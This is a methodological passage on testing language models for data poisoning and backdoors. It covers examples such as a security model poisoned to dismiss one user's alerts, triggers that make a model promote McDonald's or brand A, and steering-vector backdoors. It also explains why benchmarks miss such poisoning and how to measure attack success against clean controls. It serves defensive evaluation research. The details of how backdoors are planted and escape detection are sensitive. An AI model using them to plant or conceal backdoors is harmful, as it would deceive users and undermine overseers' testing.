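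In that passage, they estimate that an attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 would take 40,000 articles. The model's training data was 2 trillion tokens, so 0.001% is 20 million tokens, or 500 per article. The estimate assumes the attacker has to keep the poisoned share constant as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues' results cast doubt on this assumption for backdoors, but accurate text on the same subject can offset a false claim that has no trigger, so the share may matter more for such claims.

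The models in this study had no trigger, so its findings apply only partly to backdoors. The 0.001% figure is a share of pre-training tokens and is little help in estimating how many fine-tuning pairs an attacker would need. The benchmark results are more relevant. Without a trigger, a false claim can come up whenever someone asks about its subject, so it should be easier to find than one that also needs a certain phrase or language, yet the benchmarks still missed the damage. This is probably because exam questions cover a wide field and few of them touch the particular falsehoods.

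In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted incorrect biomedical facts in a model by altering 1.1% of its weights. The model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up. A model can therefore be given a false fact without getting worse at the rest of the subject.

Alber and colleagues had more success when they checked the models' output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. This method caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about one in five flags was a false alarm.

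This kind of check could also help against a backdoor if it runs on live answers, because users would supply the trigger in their prompts. It would not catch a biased choice between two legitimate products, because recommending brand A doesn't contradict any entry in a database of facts.

### A security model that dismisses one user's alerts

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical security team that uses a language model to sort alerts about suspicious activity on its computers. The team finds a fine-tuned version of its model with a better benchmark score and switches to it. Someone has poisoned this version so that it dismisses every alert from a user called Alice.

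To test the idea, they generated 1,000 simple alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. They also made 200 malicious alerts from Alice labeled "benign", and used half for training and half for testing. Adding the training half to the original 1,000 gave a dataset of 1,100 alerts, about 9.1% of them poisoned. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, on the clean and the poisoned data.

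| Model | Accuracy on the validation set | Share of Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama, clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen, no fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen emphasise that the poisoned models were about 4.5 times as accurate as the originals, yet dismissed all of Alice's alerts. The security team in their story would see only the improvement in accuracy. Not all of those dismissals were due to poisoning, because the clean Qwen model already dismissed 71% of the same alerts. Poisoning raised the dismissal rate by 80 percentage points for Llama and 29 for Qwen.

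The improvement in accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because both poisoned models scored slightly lower than a program that labelled every alert benign would. Since 85% of the original alerts were benign, such a program would score about 85% on a similar mix.

The results fit a simpler explanation than a backdoor, which is that both poisoned models called every alert benign and the untuned Qwen called every alert malicious. If 82.7% of the validation alerts were benign, this would produce the reported 82.7% for the poisoned models and 17.3% for the untuned Qwen, which add up to exactly 100%. The figures for Alice, 0% and 100%, also fit. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how the poisoned models handled malicious alerts from other users, so this remains an inference, but none of their published results rules it out.

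If the inference is right, the poisoned models weren't singling out Alice, and the experiment doesn't demonstrate a trigger. It would still show that accuracy can be misleading when one kind of case is much more common than the other. The team could easily detect this failure without knowing about Alice, by measuring accuracy on malicious alerts alone and finding that the model caught none of them. But a real backdoor for Alice would pass that test as long as few of the malicious alerts came from her.

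### Poisoning that ordinary tests can catch

Some poisoning does lower a model's general quality, and a standard test is then an easy way to detect it. In the alert experiment, Llama's accuracy was 13 points lower with poisoned data than with clean data, too large a drop to be chance even on a validation set of 100 alerts. The team in the story missed this drop because they compared the poisoned model with the untuned one. Qwen's drop of about 3 points could easily be chance.

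Developers can also use accuracy to filter training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method by Nelson and colleagues that excludes any training example that lowers the model's accuracy when added. This should work against poison that damages the model in general, but it is a poor defence against a backdoor because the poisoned examples hardly change accuracy on ordinary prompts.

Ordinary tests can give mixed evidence, as they did for Yang and colleagues' medical models. For each of three tasks, the researchers gave a clean and a poisoned version of GPT-4o three standard medical exams. They conclude that the poisoned models performed at the same level as the clean ones, which slightly overstates the similarity. The poisoned models scored lower in six of the nine comparisons, and two of the drops were more than three times the standard error of the difference. The vaccine model's score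 fell from 73.6% to 69.9% on MedMCQA, and the drug model's from 67.7% to 61.2% on PubMedQA.

The smaller of these two drops, on MedMCQA, is the better warning sign. The three clean models scored within about a point of one another on that test, so 69.9% stands out. On PubMedQA, the clean models ranged from 61.6% to 67.7%, so 61.2% is hardly unusual. A tester with only one clean model for comparison could not have known how much clean models' scores vary on each test.

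The exam scores did not reveal that the model's advice on diagnostic tests had been poisoned. The model recommended an MRI scan for 97% of patients, compared with 45.5% for its clean counterpart, but scored slightly higher than that counterpart on all three exams.

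## Designing the test: controls, prompts and sample size

If a shop's AI assistant recommends brand A to 90% of the customers who ask about earbuds, the assistant may have a backdoor, or brand A may be the best-known maker. The basic design for distinguishing these explanations has four cells: the suspect model and a clean model answer the same questions, each with and without the trigger.

### A worked example

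Suppose a tester writes 50 requests for advice on buying earbuds and 50 similar requests without the trigger, then gives all 100 to both models with the same settings. An answer counts as a success if it names brand A. The results in the table are invented.

| Model and prompts | Answers naming brand A | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect, with trigger | 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
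| Suspect, without trigger | 3 of 50 | 6% | 2% to 16% |
| Clean, with trigger | 17 of 50 | 34% | 22% to 48% |
| Clean, without trigger | 2 of 50 | 4% | 1% to 13% |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. The intervals in the table use Wilson's formula. The more common formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rates near 0 or 100%. For 3 of 50, it gives a lower limit below zero.

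The attack success rate (ASR) is 90%, meaning that 90% of customers who ask about earbuds hear about brand A. This includes customers who would also have heard about it from a clean model.

The attack success rate difference (ASRD) removes those customers by subtracting the clean model's rate on the same triggered prompts:

ASRD = 90% − 34% = 56 points.

The standard error of the 56-point difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/50 + 0.34 × 0.66/50) ≈ 0.079, so the 95% interval runs from about 40 to 72 points. This formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, but comparing them prompt by prompt usually gives a narrower interval. If the suspect model named brand A on all 17 prompts where the clean model did, the interval would be 42 to 70 points.

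The suspect model names brand A on 6% of untriggered prompts, which is its leakage rate, and the clean model does so on 4%. The interval for this 2-point gap runs from about −7 to 11 points, so the test gives no good evidence that the suspect model favours brand A without the trigger, but it can't rule out a modest preference.

The difference in differences uses all four cells:

(90% − 6%) − (34% − 4%) = 54 points,

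with an interval of about 36 to 72. It measures how much more the trigger changes the suspect model's behaviour than the clean model's. Here it's close to the ASRD because both models rarely name brand A without the trigger. But suppose the suspect model had named brand A in 60% of untriggered answers. The ASRD would still be 56 points, while the difference in differences would be (90 − 60) − (34 − 4) = 0. That model would have a general preference for brand A, which is worth knowing about but isn't a backdoor for earbuds.

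The difference in differences can mislead when a rate is close to its limit. If a model names brand A in 80% of untriggered answers, a trigger can raise that rate by at most 20 points, even if it works every time. A report should print all four counts so readers can see where the difference comes from.

### Leakage under other names

Papers use several names for the leakage rate. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) calls it the "false positive rate", the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "ASR_clean", and *BadLingual* (2025) calls it the "false rejection rate". *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* also uses the term "false negative rate" for the share of backdoored instructions that an automated security check fails to flag, not for how often the trigger fails.

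Leakage can change which backdoor looks most effective. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) trained four models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger word was present. GPT-2 had the highest ASR, at 95.2%, and TinyLlama the lowest, at 85.7%. The paper's "clean accuracy" appears to be the share of untriggered harmful requests that a model refused, which was 78.9% for GPT-2 and 98.7% for TinyLlama. If so, GPT-2 complied with about 21% of these requests without the trigger and TinyLlama with about 1%. The trigger would then have raised compliance by 74 points in GPT-2 and 84 in TinyLlama, which reverses their order. The paper gives no clean-model rates for these tests, so readers cannot calculate an ASRD.

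### Where ASRD comes from

The best argument for having a clean model comes from *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which proposed the ASRD. The paper studied text classifiers, which are much smaller and older than today's assistants. In one attack, the trigger was a writing style. The attacker rewrote texts in the style of poetry, Shakespeare, the Bible or song lyrics, and trained the classifier to give all of them the same wrong label.

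Shen and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on poisoned data and another on clean data, and tested both on the rewritten texts. The poisoned classifiers gave the attacker's label to between 90% and 98% of them, which looks like a very strong backdoor. But the clean classifiers, which had never seen the trigger, gave that label to between 79% and 91%. For hate speech, the difference was never more than 4.6 points. For film reviews and news articles, it was between 6 and 18. (The paper's appendix lists the same differences for all four styles, which seems to be a copying error, so these figures come from subtracting the rates in its main results.)

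Other triggers affected clean classifiers much less. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, the clean rate ranged from 4% to 48%, depending on the data and the classifier. When the trigger was an inserted word, the clean rate was 8% or 9% and the poisoned rate was 100%.

Shen and colleagues found two reasons why clean classifiers so often gave the attacker's label to restyled text. Some rewritten texts were so unlike the training data that a mistake was unsurprising. This was true of 21.1% of the texts in a test on film reviews turned into poetry. In other cases, the rewriting turned a bad review into a good one, so the attacker's label was correct.

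A question about earbuds has a similar effect on a shopping assistant, because brand A is a reasonable answer to it. The worked example's clean rate of 34% is plausible, since Li and colleagues report only that their clean model stayed below 35% on brand recommendations. Shen and colleagues call an attack significantly overestimated if the clean rate is more than a quarter of the poisoned rate. The example's 90% is overestimated by that standard too, although a 56-point difference would still be serious.

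The formula takes the absolute value of the difference, which is a mistake for recommendations. A model that names the promoted brand less often than the clean model does would get a positive score, as if the promotion had worked. A tester should keep the sign to distinguish an increase from a decrease.

Some studies try to account for the classifier's own mistakes by excluding items. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an ASR for classifiers that counts only items the model labels correctly before the trigger is added. This removes errors on the original text but not errors caused by the rewriting, which were the problem in the style experiments, so a clean model is still needed for comparison.

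### Testing without a clean model

When the publisher hasn't released the training data, the tester can get the closest substitute for a clean model by fine-tuning the same base model on trusted data for the same task. The clean rate will be only approximate, because different data can produce different preferences.

Using the unmodified base model as the control takes less work than fine-tuning a clean one, and is sometimes good enough. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) planted backdoors in FLAN-T5, a small model that already followed instructions, so that it would call a negative review positive when the trigger was present. They also tested two controls, the original FLAN-T5 and a version fine-tuned without poison. On film reviews with one trigger phrase, the original model was wrong 13.6% of the time and the clean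 fine-tuned version 9.9%, compared with 99.2% for the backdoored model. With single-word triggers, the gap between the controls reached about 8 points. An error of that size matters little when the backdoor adds 85 points, but it would be larger than the entire effect of a backdoor that adds 5.

The base model can also be a poor control. In Karlsen and Eilertsen's security experiment, using it would have put the poisoned Qwen's ASRD at 100 points instead of 29, because fine-tuning on clean data alone had already made the model dismiss most of Alice's alerts. The base model is likely to work better when fine-tuning has changed the task very little. If the base model is itself suspect, the tester needs a trusted copy instead.

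If neither option is available, the tester can still compare the suspect model's triggered and untriggered answers. In the worked example this difference is 84 points, but a clean model would also have shown 30 of them. A report that has only this figure shouldn't call it an ASRD.

### Neighbouring topics as controls

Untriggered prompts are easy to write when the trigger is a fixed string. The tester asks the same question with and without the string, so that nothing else changes. It also helps to try an unrelated string of similar length in the same place, in case any odd insertion changes the model's answers.

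A tester can't remove a semantic trigger without changing the question, because the trigger is the topic. If the untriggered prompts ask for poems and help with spreadsheets, even a model with no backdoor will name an earbud maker far more often with the trigger than without it. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, classes attacks with topic triggers as "triggerless", but a tester still has to vary the topic and keep the rest of the prompt as similar as possible.

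The control prompt should therefore be close to the threat scenario but outside it, on a neighbouring topic where brand A could also come up. If the company makes loudspeakers, the tester can pair "Which earbuds should I buy for running?" with "Which loudspeakers should I buy for a small kitchen?" In both, the customer asks for a recommendation and mentions how they will use the product. The prompts in a pair should also match in length, tone and price range, because a clean model may name different brands to a student on a budget and to an audio enthusiast.

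Matching won't be perfect, since brand A may be famous for earbuds and obscure for loudspeakers. The clean model's answers show the effect of changing the topic alone, and the difference in differences subtracts that effect.

Ordinary prompts still help show how far the behaviour spreads, but they need a separate leakage rate. Suppose 10 of the 50 untriggered prompts in the example were about loudspeakers, 40 were about unrelated subjects, and all three cases of leakage came from the loudspeaker prompts. The overall leakage rate would be 6%, but the rate for loudspeakers would be 30%. This would suggest that the trigger is closer to "audio equipment" than "earbuds", though the tester would need more than 10 loudspeaker prompts to be sure.

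### Partial and paraphrased triggers

Testing only the exact trigger can understate the range of inputs that activate a backdoor. A customer may write "wireless headphones that go in your ears" instead of "earbuds", and the words of a fixed phrase may appear in a different order or with one missing.

Raghuram and colleagues measured how much changing a trigger's wording matters. They added the phrase "tell me seriously" to 181 positive film reviews, 5% of the positive reviews in the training set, without changing the labels. They then added it to negative reviews and counted how often the model called them positive. The full phrase worked 99.2% of the time, but "seriously" alone worked only 20.9% of the time. The rate for clean models with similar triggers was 7% to 10%, so the single word probably kept some of the phrase's effect.

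A backdoor can still work when a synonym replaces a word in its trigger, but how often it works can vary a lot with the test prompts. A model with the trigger "Give your honest opinion" gave the attacker's answer on all the film reviews in one test set. Replacing "honest" with "truthful" or "sincere" kept the rate above 99%, and "candid" lowered it to 95.6%. On Amazon product reviews, "candid" lowered the rate to 67.2%.

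The phrase's position also mattered. A model trained with the phrase at the end of the review had an ASR of 99.2% when the phrase was at the end of the test review, 67.9% when it was at the start and 35.2% when it was in a random place. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) also reports large drops when the two words of the trigger "James Bond" were swapped or one was missing, though variants such as "Jim Bond" still had part of the effect.

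By contrast, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position made little difference, and that alternative trigger words also produced harmful responses. The conflicting results may come from differences in the models and target behaviours. A model trained to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a strange word may learn to respond to strange words in general, whereas a sentiment classifier could learn something closer to the exact trigger phrase. This explanation is a guess, and a tester can't assume either pattern.

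Testers should put each kind of trigger variant in its own group and run the clean model on every group. Pooling exact and altered triggers gives an average that depends mostly on how many of each the tester wrote. For the trigger "fast food", one group would be questions about fast food that avoid the phrase. If the ASRD in that group is close to the ASRD for the exact phrase, the model is responding to the topic, and if it's close to zero, the model is responding to the phrase itself.

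### How many prompts

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on the prompts as well as the model. In Raghuram and colleagues' experiment, the same model and trigger phrase gave an ASR of 99.2% on one set of film reviews, 72.9% on another, 85.0% on Yelp reviews and 77.5% on Amazon reviews. Test prompts should therefore resemble the questions that people in the threat scenario would ask, and shouldn't repeat the poisoned examples if the tester has them.

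Fifty prompts per cell are enough to detect the large effect in the worked example but too few to detect a subtle one. With a clean rate of 34%, 50 prompts give a tester an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 27 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 10-point rise with the same probability takes about 370 triggered prompts per model. A backdoor that moved 10% of customers to brand A could be worth paying for, and a 50-prompt test would probably miss it.

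Measuring a low leakage rate also takes many prompts. If the suspect model never names brand A in n untriggered answers, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is about 3/n. No leakage in 50 answers is therefore compatible with a true rate of 6%. To show that leakage is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 answers with no leakage.

### Repeated answers and training runs

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different recommendations. The tester should ask each question several times, with the settings that real users get. But ten answers to one question are less informative than one answer to each of ten questions. If m is the number of answers per prompt, n the number of prompts and ρ the correlation between answers to the same prompt, the effective sample size is about

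nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 50 prompts, ten answers each and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the 500 answers give about as much information as 91 independent ones. Treating all 500 as independent would make the confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be. A simple remedy is to calculate the success rate for each prompt and base the interval on those 50 rates. Slight rewordings of one question should likewise be grouped as a single prompt.

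Using more prompts doesn't reduce the chance differences between training runs. Someone testing a single downloaded model can't retrain it, but can train several clean models and check whether the suspect model falls outside the range expected of clean models. Suppose five clean models name brand A in 28%, 30%, 34%, 37% and 41% of triggered answers. Their mean is 34% and their standard deviation is 5.2 points, so a sixth clean model would probably fall between about 18% and 50%. A suspect model at 90% is far outside this range, but one at 45% is inside it, even though it is 17 points above the lowest of the five.

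A researcher who claims that a poisoning method reliably produces a backdoor also has to repeat the poisoned training. Three runs are common, but they give a wide confidence interval. If three runs give ASRDs of 50, 56 and 62 points, the 95% interval for the mean is 41 to 71. With five runs and the same spread, the interval would be about 49 to 63. In Makhlouf and colleagues' work on extracting personal data, one average from three runs was 5 phone numbers, plus or minus 12. Those runs repeated the text generation rather than the training, but the arithmetic is the same.

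### String matching and model judges

All these calculations depend on scoring the answers correctly. The simplest method is string matching, in which a program looks for a fixed piece of text. Zhou and colleagues describe two versions: "exact match", where the whole output has to equal the target, and "contain", where the target only has to appear somewhere in the output. *BadTemplate* (2026) uses "contain", which works for a classifier's label or for a web address that would not otherwise appear in the answer.

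For a recommendation, the looser version counts "I would avoid brand A" as a success. It also misses an answer that recommends brand A's best-selling model without naming the company. Searching for patterns can also greatly overcount. In a test for data leaks rather than backdoors, Makhlouf and colleagues searched one model's output for anything that looked like an email address. They found an average of 1,632 per run, but only 27 matched addresses they had verified in the training data. The 27 is a minimum because they could check only one collection of emails.

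A model judge can read the answer in context, but its score depends on which model is used and what it is asked. Das and colleagues have GPT-5-nano rate how negative an answer is from 0 to 10, and turn the result into a percentage. They expect a more advanced judge to give different absolute scores but the same relative trends, which is plausible but needs checking. Their percentage measures average negativity rather than attack success rate (ASR), so ten mildly negative answers that score 5 give the same 50% as five hostile answers that score 10 and five neutral ones that score 0.

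To measure the attack success rate (ASR), a tester should ask the judge a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the answer recommends brand A first. The judge shouldn't know which model wrote the answer, and it should be a different model from those under test. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* uses a separate model, GPT-5.2, to grade quality, and string matching to decide whether the attack succeeded.

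### Checking the judge against people

To measure how often the judge is wrong, at least two people should label a sample of answers from all four cells, without seeing the judge's labels or each other's. Overall agreement is a poor measure of the judge's accuracy. In the suspect model's triggered cell, where 90% of answers are successes, a judge that marked every answer a success would agree with people 90% of the time.

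Two error rates are more useful: the judge's sensitivity s, which is the share of real successes it catches, and its false-positive rate f, which is the share of other answers it wrongly counts as successes. If both are the same in every cell, the tester can correct a measured rate with

true rate = (measured rate − f)/(s − f).

Suppose s is 95% and f is 3%. Correcting for the judge's errors then raises the suspect model's ASR from 90% to 94.6% and lowers the clean model's from 34% to 33.7%, so the ASRD rises from 56 to 61 points. The leakage rate falls from 6% to 3.3%, which means almost half of the apparent leakage was due to those errors.

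The accuracy of the correction depends on the human labels used to estimate the judge's error rates. If people checked 100 answers that weren't successes and the judge got three wrong, the 95% interval for f runs from about 1% to 8%, and the upper end exceeds the measured leakage rate. For untriggered answers, it's easier for people to read every answer the judge flagged (five in the example) and a sample of those it passed. The error rates may also differ between models. The judge might misclassify a backdoored model's praise of brand A more often than ordinary advice, and then a single correction for all four cells would be wrong.

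### Perfect scores on incoherent text

A success rule can measure the wrong thing even when it is applied correctly. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) backdoored models that answer questions about pictures so that they named BMW when asked about other makes of car. The researchers did this by changing the model's code, not by fine-tuning. The trigger word "car" caused the code to add a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and the researchers could adjust the strength of that addition.

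Briglia and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA, on 7,517 photographs of cars that weren't BMWs. An answer counted as a success if it contained "BMW" and didn't contain the real make. For Qwen3-VL, the ASR was 0.65% at strength 1, 33.8% at strength 2, 99.1% at strength 3 and 100% at strength 4. The researchers chose strength 3 because, they report, the model produced incoherent text at strength 4, and its answers still counted as successes because they contained "BMW". For LLaVA, the ASR peaked at 99.8% at strength 2 and fell to zero at strength 4, so a damaged model can score either very high or very low under the same rule.

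Measuring clean utility wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the added vector had no effect without the trigger. The tester also has to grade the quality of the triggered answers. A fine-tuned model could fail in a similar way if it learned to repeat a brand name instead of recommending the product, and few customers would follow such advice. An attack success rate (ASR) for recommendations should therefore count only answers that a customer could read and act on, and testers should report the share of incoherent answers separately.

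## Scoring biased recommendations

Two testers can ask the same models the same 50 questions about earbuds and report different attack success rates if one counts every answer that mentions "brand A" and the other counts only answers that advise the customer to buy it. The right rule depends on whether the model writes free text, ranks products or gives an opinion.

### Mentions, first places and endorsements

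The simplest measure for free text is the mention rate, the share of answers that contain the brand's name. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), an early study of promotion through poisoned data, used it. The paper's method, AutoPoison, aimed to make a model mention McDonald's in answers to requests of every kind. It used no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the strict sense, but the scoring problem is the same.

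The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OPT, an older family of open models, on 52,000 examples, between 1% and 10% of which they had poisoned. They then gave the models about 15,000 new requests and counted the answers that contained "McDonald's". Models trained on more poisoned examples mentioned McDonald's more often, though the paper shows the rates only as curves on a graph.

In the published examples, a poisoned model suggested a McDonald's theme when asked for dinner party ideas. Asked for an unpopular opinion, it said that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain. It also suggested the scent of an Egg McMuffin with bacon as a bad idea for a cologne, and put McDonald's at the top of a list of Sweden's most famous companies. All four answers count as successes under the mention rate, but only the party theme is much use to an advertiser. The unpopular opinion is an insult, and the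 Swedish listing is a false claim.

A second rule is the first-named share, the share of answers in which brand A is the first brand to appear. Only one brand can come first in an answer, so when brand A gains, the tester can see which rival lost. Mention rates can all rise together. If fine-tuning makes a model's answers longer, the model may list five brands instead of two, which raises brand A's mention rate along with its rivals' rates. A tester who relies on mentions should therefore calculate the rate for the main rivals too. The weakness of the first-named share is that the first brand named isn't always the one recommended, as in "Brand A is the best known, but brand B is better for running."

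The endorsement rate is the share of answers that advise the user to choose the brand. It is the closest of the three measures to the harm, but a person or a model judge has to read each answer. It also misses promotion that stops short of advice. In an example from Li and colleagues, the poisoned model is asked why people choose fast food over home cooking, and it calls McDonald's a go-to choice for people in a hurry. An advertiser would probably pay for that mention, but a strict judge might not count it as a recommendation.

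Mention rates and endorsement rates can give very different results. Suppose that, out of 50 answers each, the suspect model mentions brand A in 45 and endorses it in 10, while the clean model mentions it in 17 and endorses it in 9. The attack success rate difference (ASRD), which is the suspect model's rate minus the clean model's, is 56 points for mentions and 2 points for endorsements. Reporting only the first figure would overstate how much more often the suspect model tells people to buy brand A, and reporting only the second would hide the extra publicity it gives the brand.

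A fictional brand avoids some of these problems. The AutoPoison researchers also tried to promote a fictional "Snake Emporium" and found that it affected the model more than the real brand did. A clean model almost never produces an invented name, so nearly every mention comes from the poisoning. This makes a fictional brand useful for checking that a test works, but a poor measure of how far an attacker could raise the rate for a real brand, which the model already associates with particular products and situations.

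A benchmark can't reliably show whether poisoning reduced a model's clean utility if the clean model already scores near chance. In the same study, the clean 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.39% on MMLU and the one poisoned with AutoPoison scored 25.36%. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%, and the poisoned model's score could hardly have been lower even if the poisoning had done damage.

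### The clean rate in the fast food test

Li and colleagues built AutoBackdoor, a system in which an AI agent chooses the trigger, writes the poisoned examples and runs the fine-tuning. For the recommendation test with "fast food" and McDonald's, they added 10, 50, 100 or 200 poisoned pairs to 1,000 ordinary ones, then tested each model on 50 triggered prompts.

A program searched each answer for the restaurant brand's name. For garbled or off-topic answers, a GPT judge decided whether the name appeared in a natural and meaningful context. The score measures how often answers mentioned the restaurant, excluding nonsensical mentions, but not whether they recommended it.

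| Poisoned pairs | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.7% | 46.3% | 30.8% |
| 50 | 66.1% | 74.1% | 62.8% |
| 100 | 89.0% | 92.8% | 82.5% |
| 200 | 96.3% | 94.2% | 94.7% |

Li and colleagues describe the performance with 10 poisoned pairs as robust and highlight LLaMA, which named McDonald's in 60.7% of its answers. The main results give no clean-model rate for comparison, but an appendix gives one for LLaMA only, 33.4%. The 10 poisoned pairs therefore added about 27 points, less than half of the 60.7%. If each rate comes from 50 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 8 to 46 points. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

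For Qwen, 10 poisoned pairs may have had no effect. The attack scored 30.8%, which is lower than LLaMA's clean rate, although Qwen's own clean rate could be different. Li and colleagues also tested four older attacks on Qwen with 10 poisoned pairs each, and all of them scored between 30% and 37%. Since all five attacks scored similarly low, the most likely explanation is that none of them worked and that Qwen would score about the same without poisoning.

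They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's public service, and with 10 poisoned pairs it named McDonald's 47.1% of the time. Without a clean model's rate for comparison, we can't tell whether the effect was large or small. With 100 pairs the rate was 98.0%, which is much stronger evidence of an effect because an untouched model is unlikely to name one chain in almost every answer.

The appendix also has clean rates for four other brands, each with its own trigger and 200 poisoned pairs.

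| Trigger | Brand | Clean LLaMA | Poisoned LLaMA | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast food | McDonald's | 33.4% | 96.8% | 63 points |
| AI company | Apple | 28.6% | 94.7% | 66 points |
| electric car | Tesla | 35.9% | 93.2% | 57 points |
| sportswear | Nike | 28.5% | 91.6% | 63 points |
| coffee shop | Starbucks | 26.2% | 95.4% | 69 points |

McDonald's has the highest attack success rate, but Starbucks has the largest difference. All five effects are big, so the main finding holds after the correction. The clean model's rates more likely reflect how famous the brands are than random guessing, which Li and colleagues say it did no better than. The model wasn't picking from a fixed list, and if it had chosen evenly among dozens of restaurant chains, it would have named McDonald's far less than a third of the time. Li and colleagues also don't say whether or how they trained the clean model,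 so it may be the original LLaMA rather than a version fine-tuned on the 1,000 ordinary pairs.

The clean rate also depends on the questions. A model is much more likely to name a brand when asked "Which fast food chain is best for a quick lunch?" than when asked "Why is fast food so popular?" A clean rate of 33% could be an average of 60% on the first kind of question and 5% on the second. Testers learn more by scoring the two kinds separately, because a planted brand name is easiest to detect on questions where a clean model would rarely name a brand.

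Small differences in these results deserve little weight. With 50 prompts and one answer to each, every rate should be a multiple of 2%, but none of the twelve rates in the first table are. The tests must have involved more answers, or some averaging that the paper doesn't describe. For McDonald's with 200 pairs, the figure is 96.3% in one table and 96.8% in another. A third table has 91.4% for what looks like the same set-up, though it doesn't name the task. Whatever caused this spread could easily produce a gap of a few points between two attack methods.

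The comparison with older attacks also doesn't show whether those attacks' triggers caused the biased answers. The triggers were fixed strings, such as the invented word "BadMagic", but in the examples that Li and colleagues print, the word appears inside questions about fast food. A model that had learned to name McDonald's in every answer about fast food would score just as well, even if it ignored "BadMagic". Asking the same questions without the word would show how often the model names McDonald's anyway, but Li and colleagues don't report this leakage rate. They measure clean utility on general questions, which would reveal little about how the model answers questions about restaurants.

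### Ranked lists and fixed choices

Many shopping assistants rank the products that a search has found, or pick one of them, instead of writing open-ended recommendations. This makes scoring easier, because the tester knows every option the model could have chosen.

For ranked lists, the usual measure is the hit rate, the share of lists in which the target is among the top k places. Paeng's earbud experiments used k = 2. The choice of k can change the result completely. If a backdoor moves brand A from fourth place to second in every list, the hit rate rises from 0 to 100% for k = 3 but stays at 0 for k = 1. The tester should fix k before seeing the results and match it to what customers see, such as the three products that fit on a phone screen.

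Rank change uses more of the information in each list. It is the target brand's rank from the clean model minus its rank from the suspect model, for the same request and candidates. It can't be calculated directly when either model leaves the brand out. Suppose each model writes 50 lists of five products. The clean model includes brand A in 20 lists, always in second place, and the suspect model includes it in 45, always in third. Averaging ranks over only the lists that include brand A gives a rank change of −1, which suggests a drop of one place, although the brand now appears more than twice as often.

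A simple fix is to treat a missing product as if it came just after the end of the list, in sixth place here. The average ranks are then

clean: (20 × 2 + 30 × 6)/50 = 4.4,

suspect: (45 × 3 + 5 × 6)/50 = 3.3,

and brand A has moved up by 1.1 places. Sixth place is an arbitrary penalty, so the report should also give the number of lists that left the brand out.

Neither measure shows whether customers got a worse product. If brand A is the best choice, putting it first does no harm. To measure harm, the tester has to write requests that have a best answer, such as one from a customer who needs waterproof earbuds for under £60 when only one of three products qualifies. The displacement rate is the share of these requests on which the model chooses the target even though another option is better.

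The invented results below cover 100 such requests. Brand A is the best option for 30 of them, and a rival is best for the other 70.

| | Clean model | Suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses brand A when it is best | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Chooses brand A when a rival is best | 6 of 70 | 60 of 70 |
| Chooses brand A overall | 34% | 90% |
| Displacement rate | 9% | 86% |

The overall difference is 56 points, as in the earlier example of a shop's assistant, but the difference in displacement is 77 points. The overall difference is smaller because it includes customers for whom brand A was right anyway. A backdoor that only broke ties between equally good products would raise the overall rate without changing the displacement rate.

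Displacement still treats a trivial loss and a serious one alike. Recommending earbuds that cost £2 more than an identical pair counts the same as recommending earbuds that aren't waterproof to a swimmer. A tester can measure the size of the slant by offering two products with the same specifications and raising brand A's price in steps until the model picks it only half the time. If the clean model reaches that point when the prices are equal and the suspect model reaches it when brand A costs £25 more, the slant is worth about £25. Some backdoored models would still pick brand A more than half the time at every price tested, and the tester would then report the highest price tried.

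When a model chooses from a fixed set of products, it may favour whichever comes first in the prompt, so each product should appear in each position equally often. Testers can also swap the brand names while leaving the specifications where they are. If the model still picks the same brand, the name is determining its choice. A clean model may have brand preferences too, so it must be tested the same way.

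Scoring also needs a rule for refusals to choose. Suppose the clean model picks brand A in 17 of 50 answers, picks a rival in 13, and says in the other 20 that all the products are fine. Its rate for brand A is 34% of all answers but 57% of the answers that choose a brand. If the backdoored model always chooses, dropping the refusals raises only the clean model's rate, which shrinks the apparent effect, and it compares the models on different sets of questions. It is safer to keep every prompt in the denominator and report refusals in a separate row.

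### Sentiment scores from a model judge

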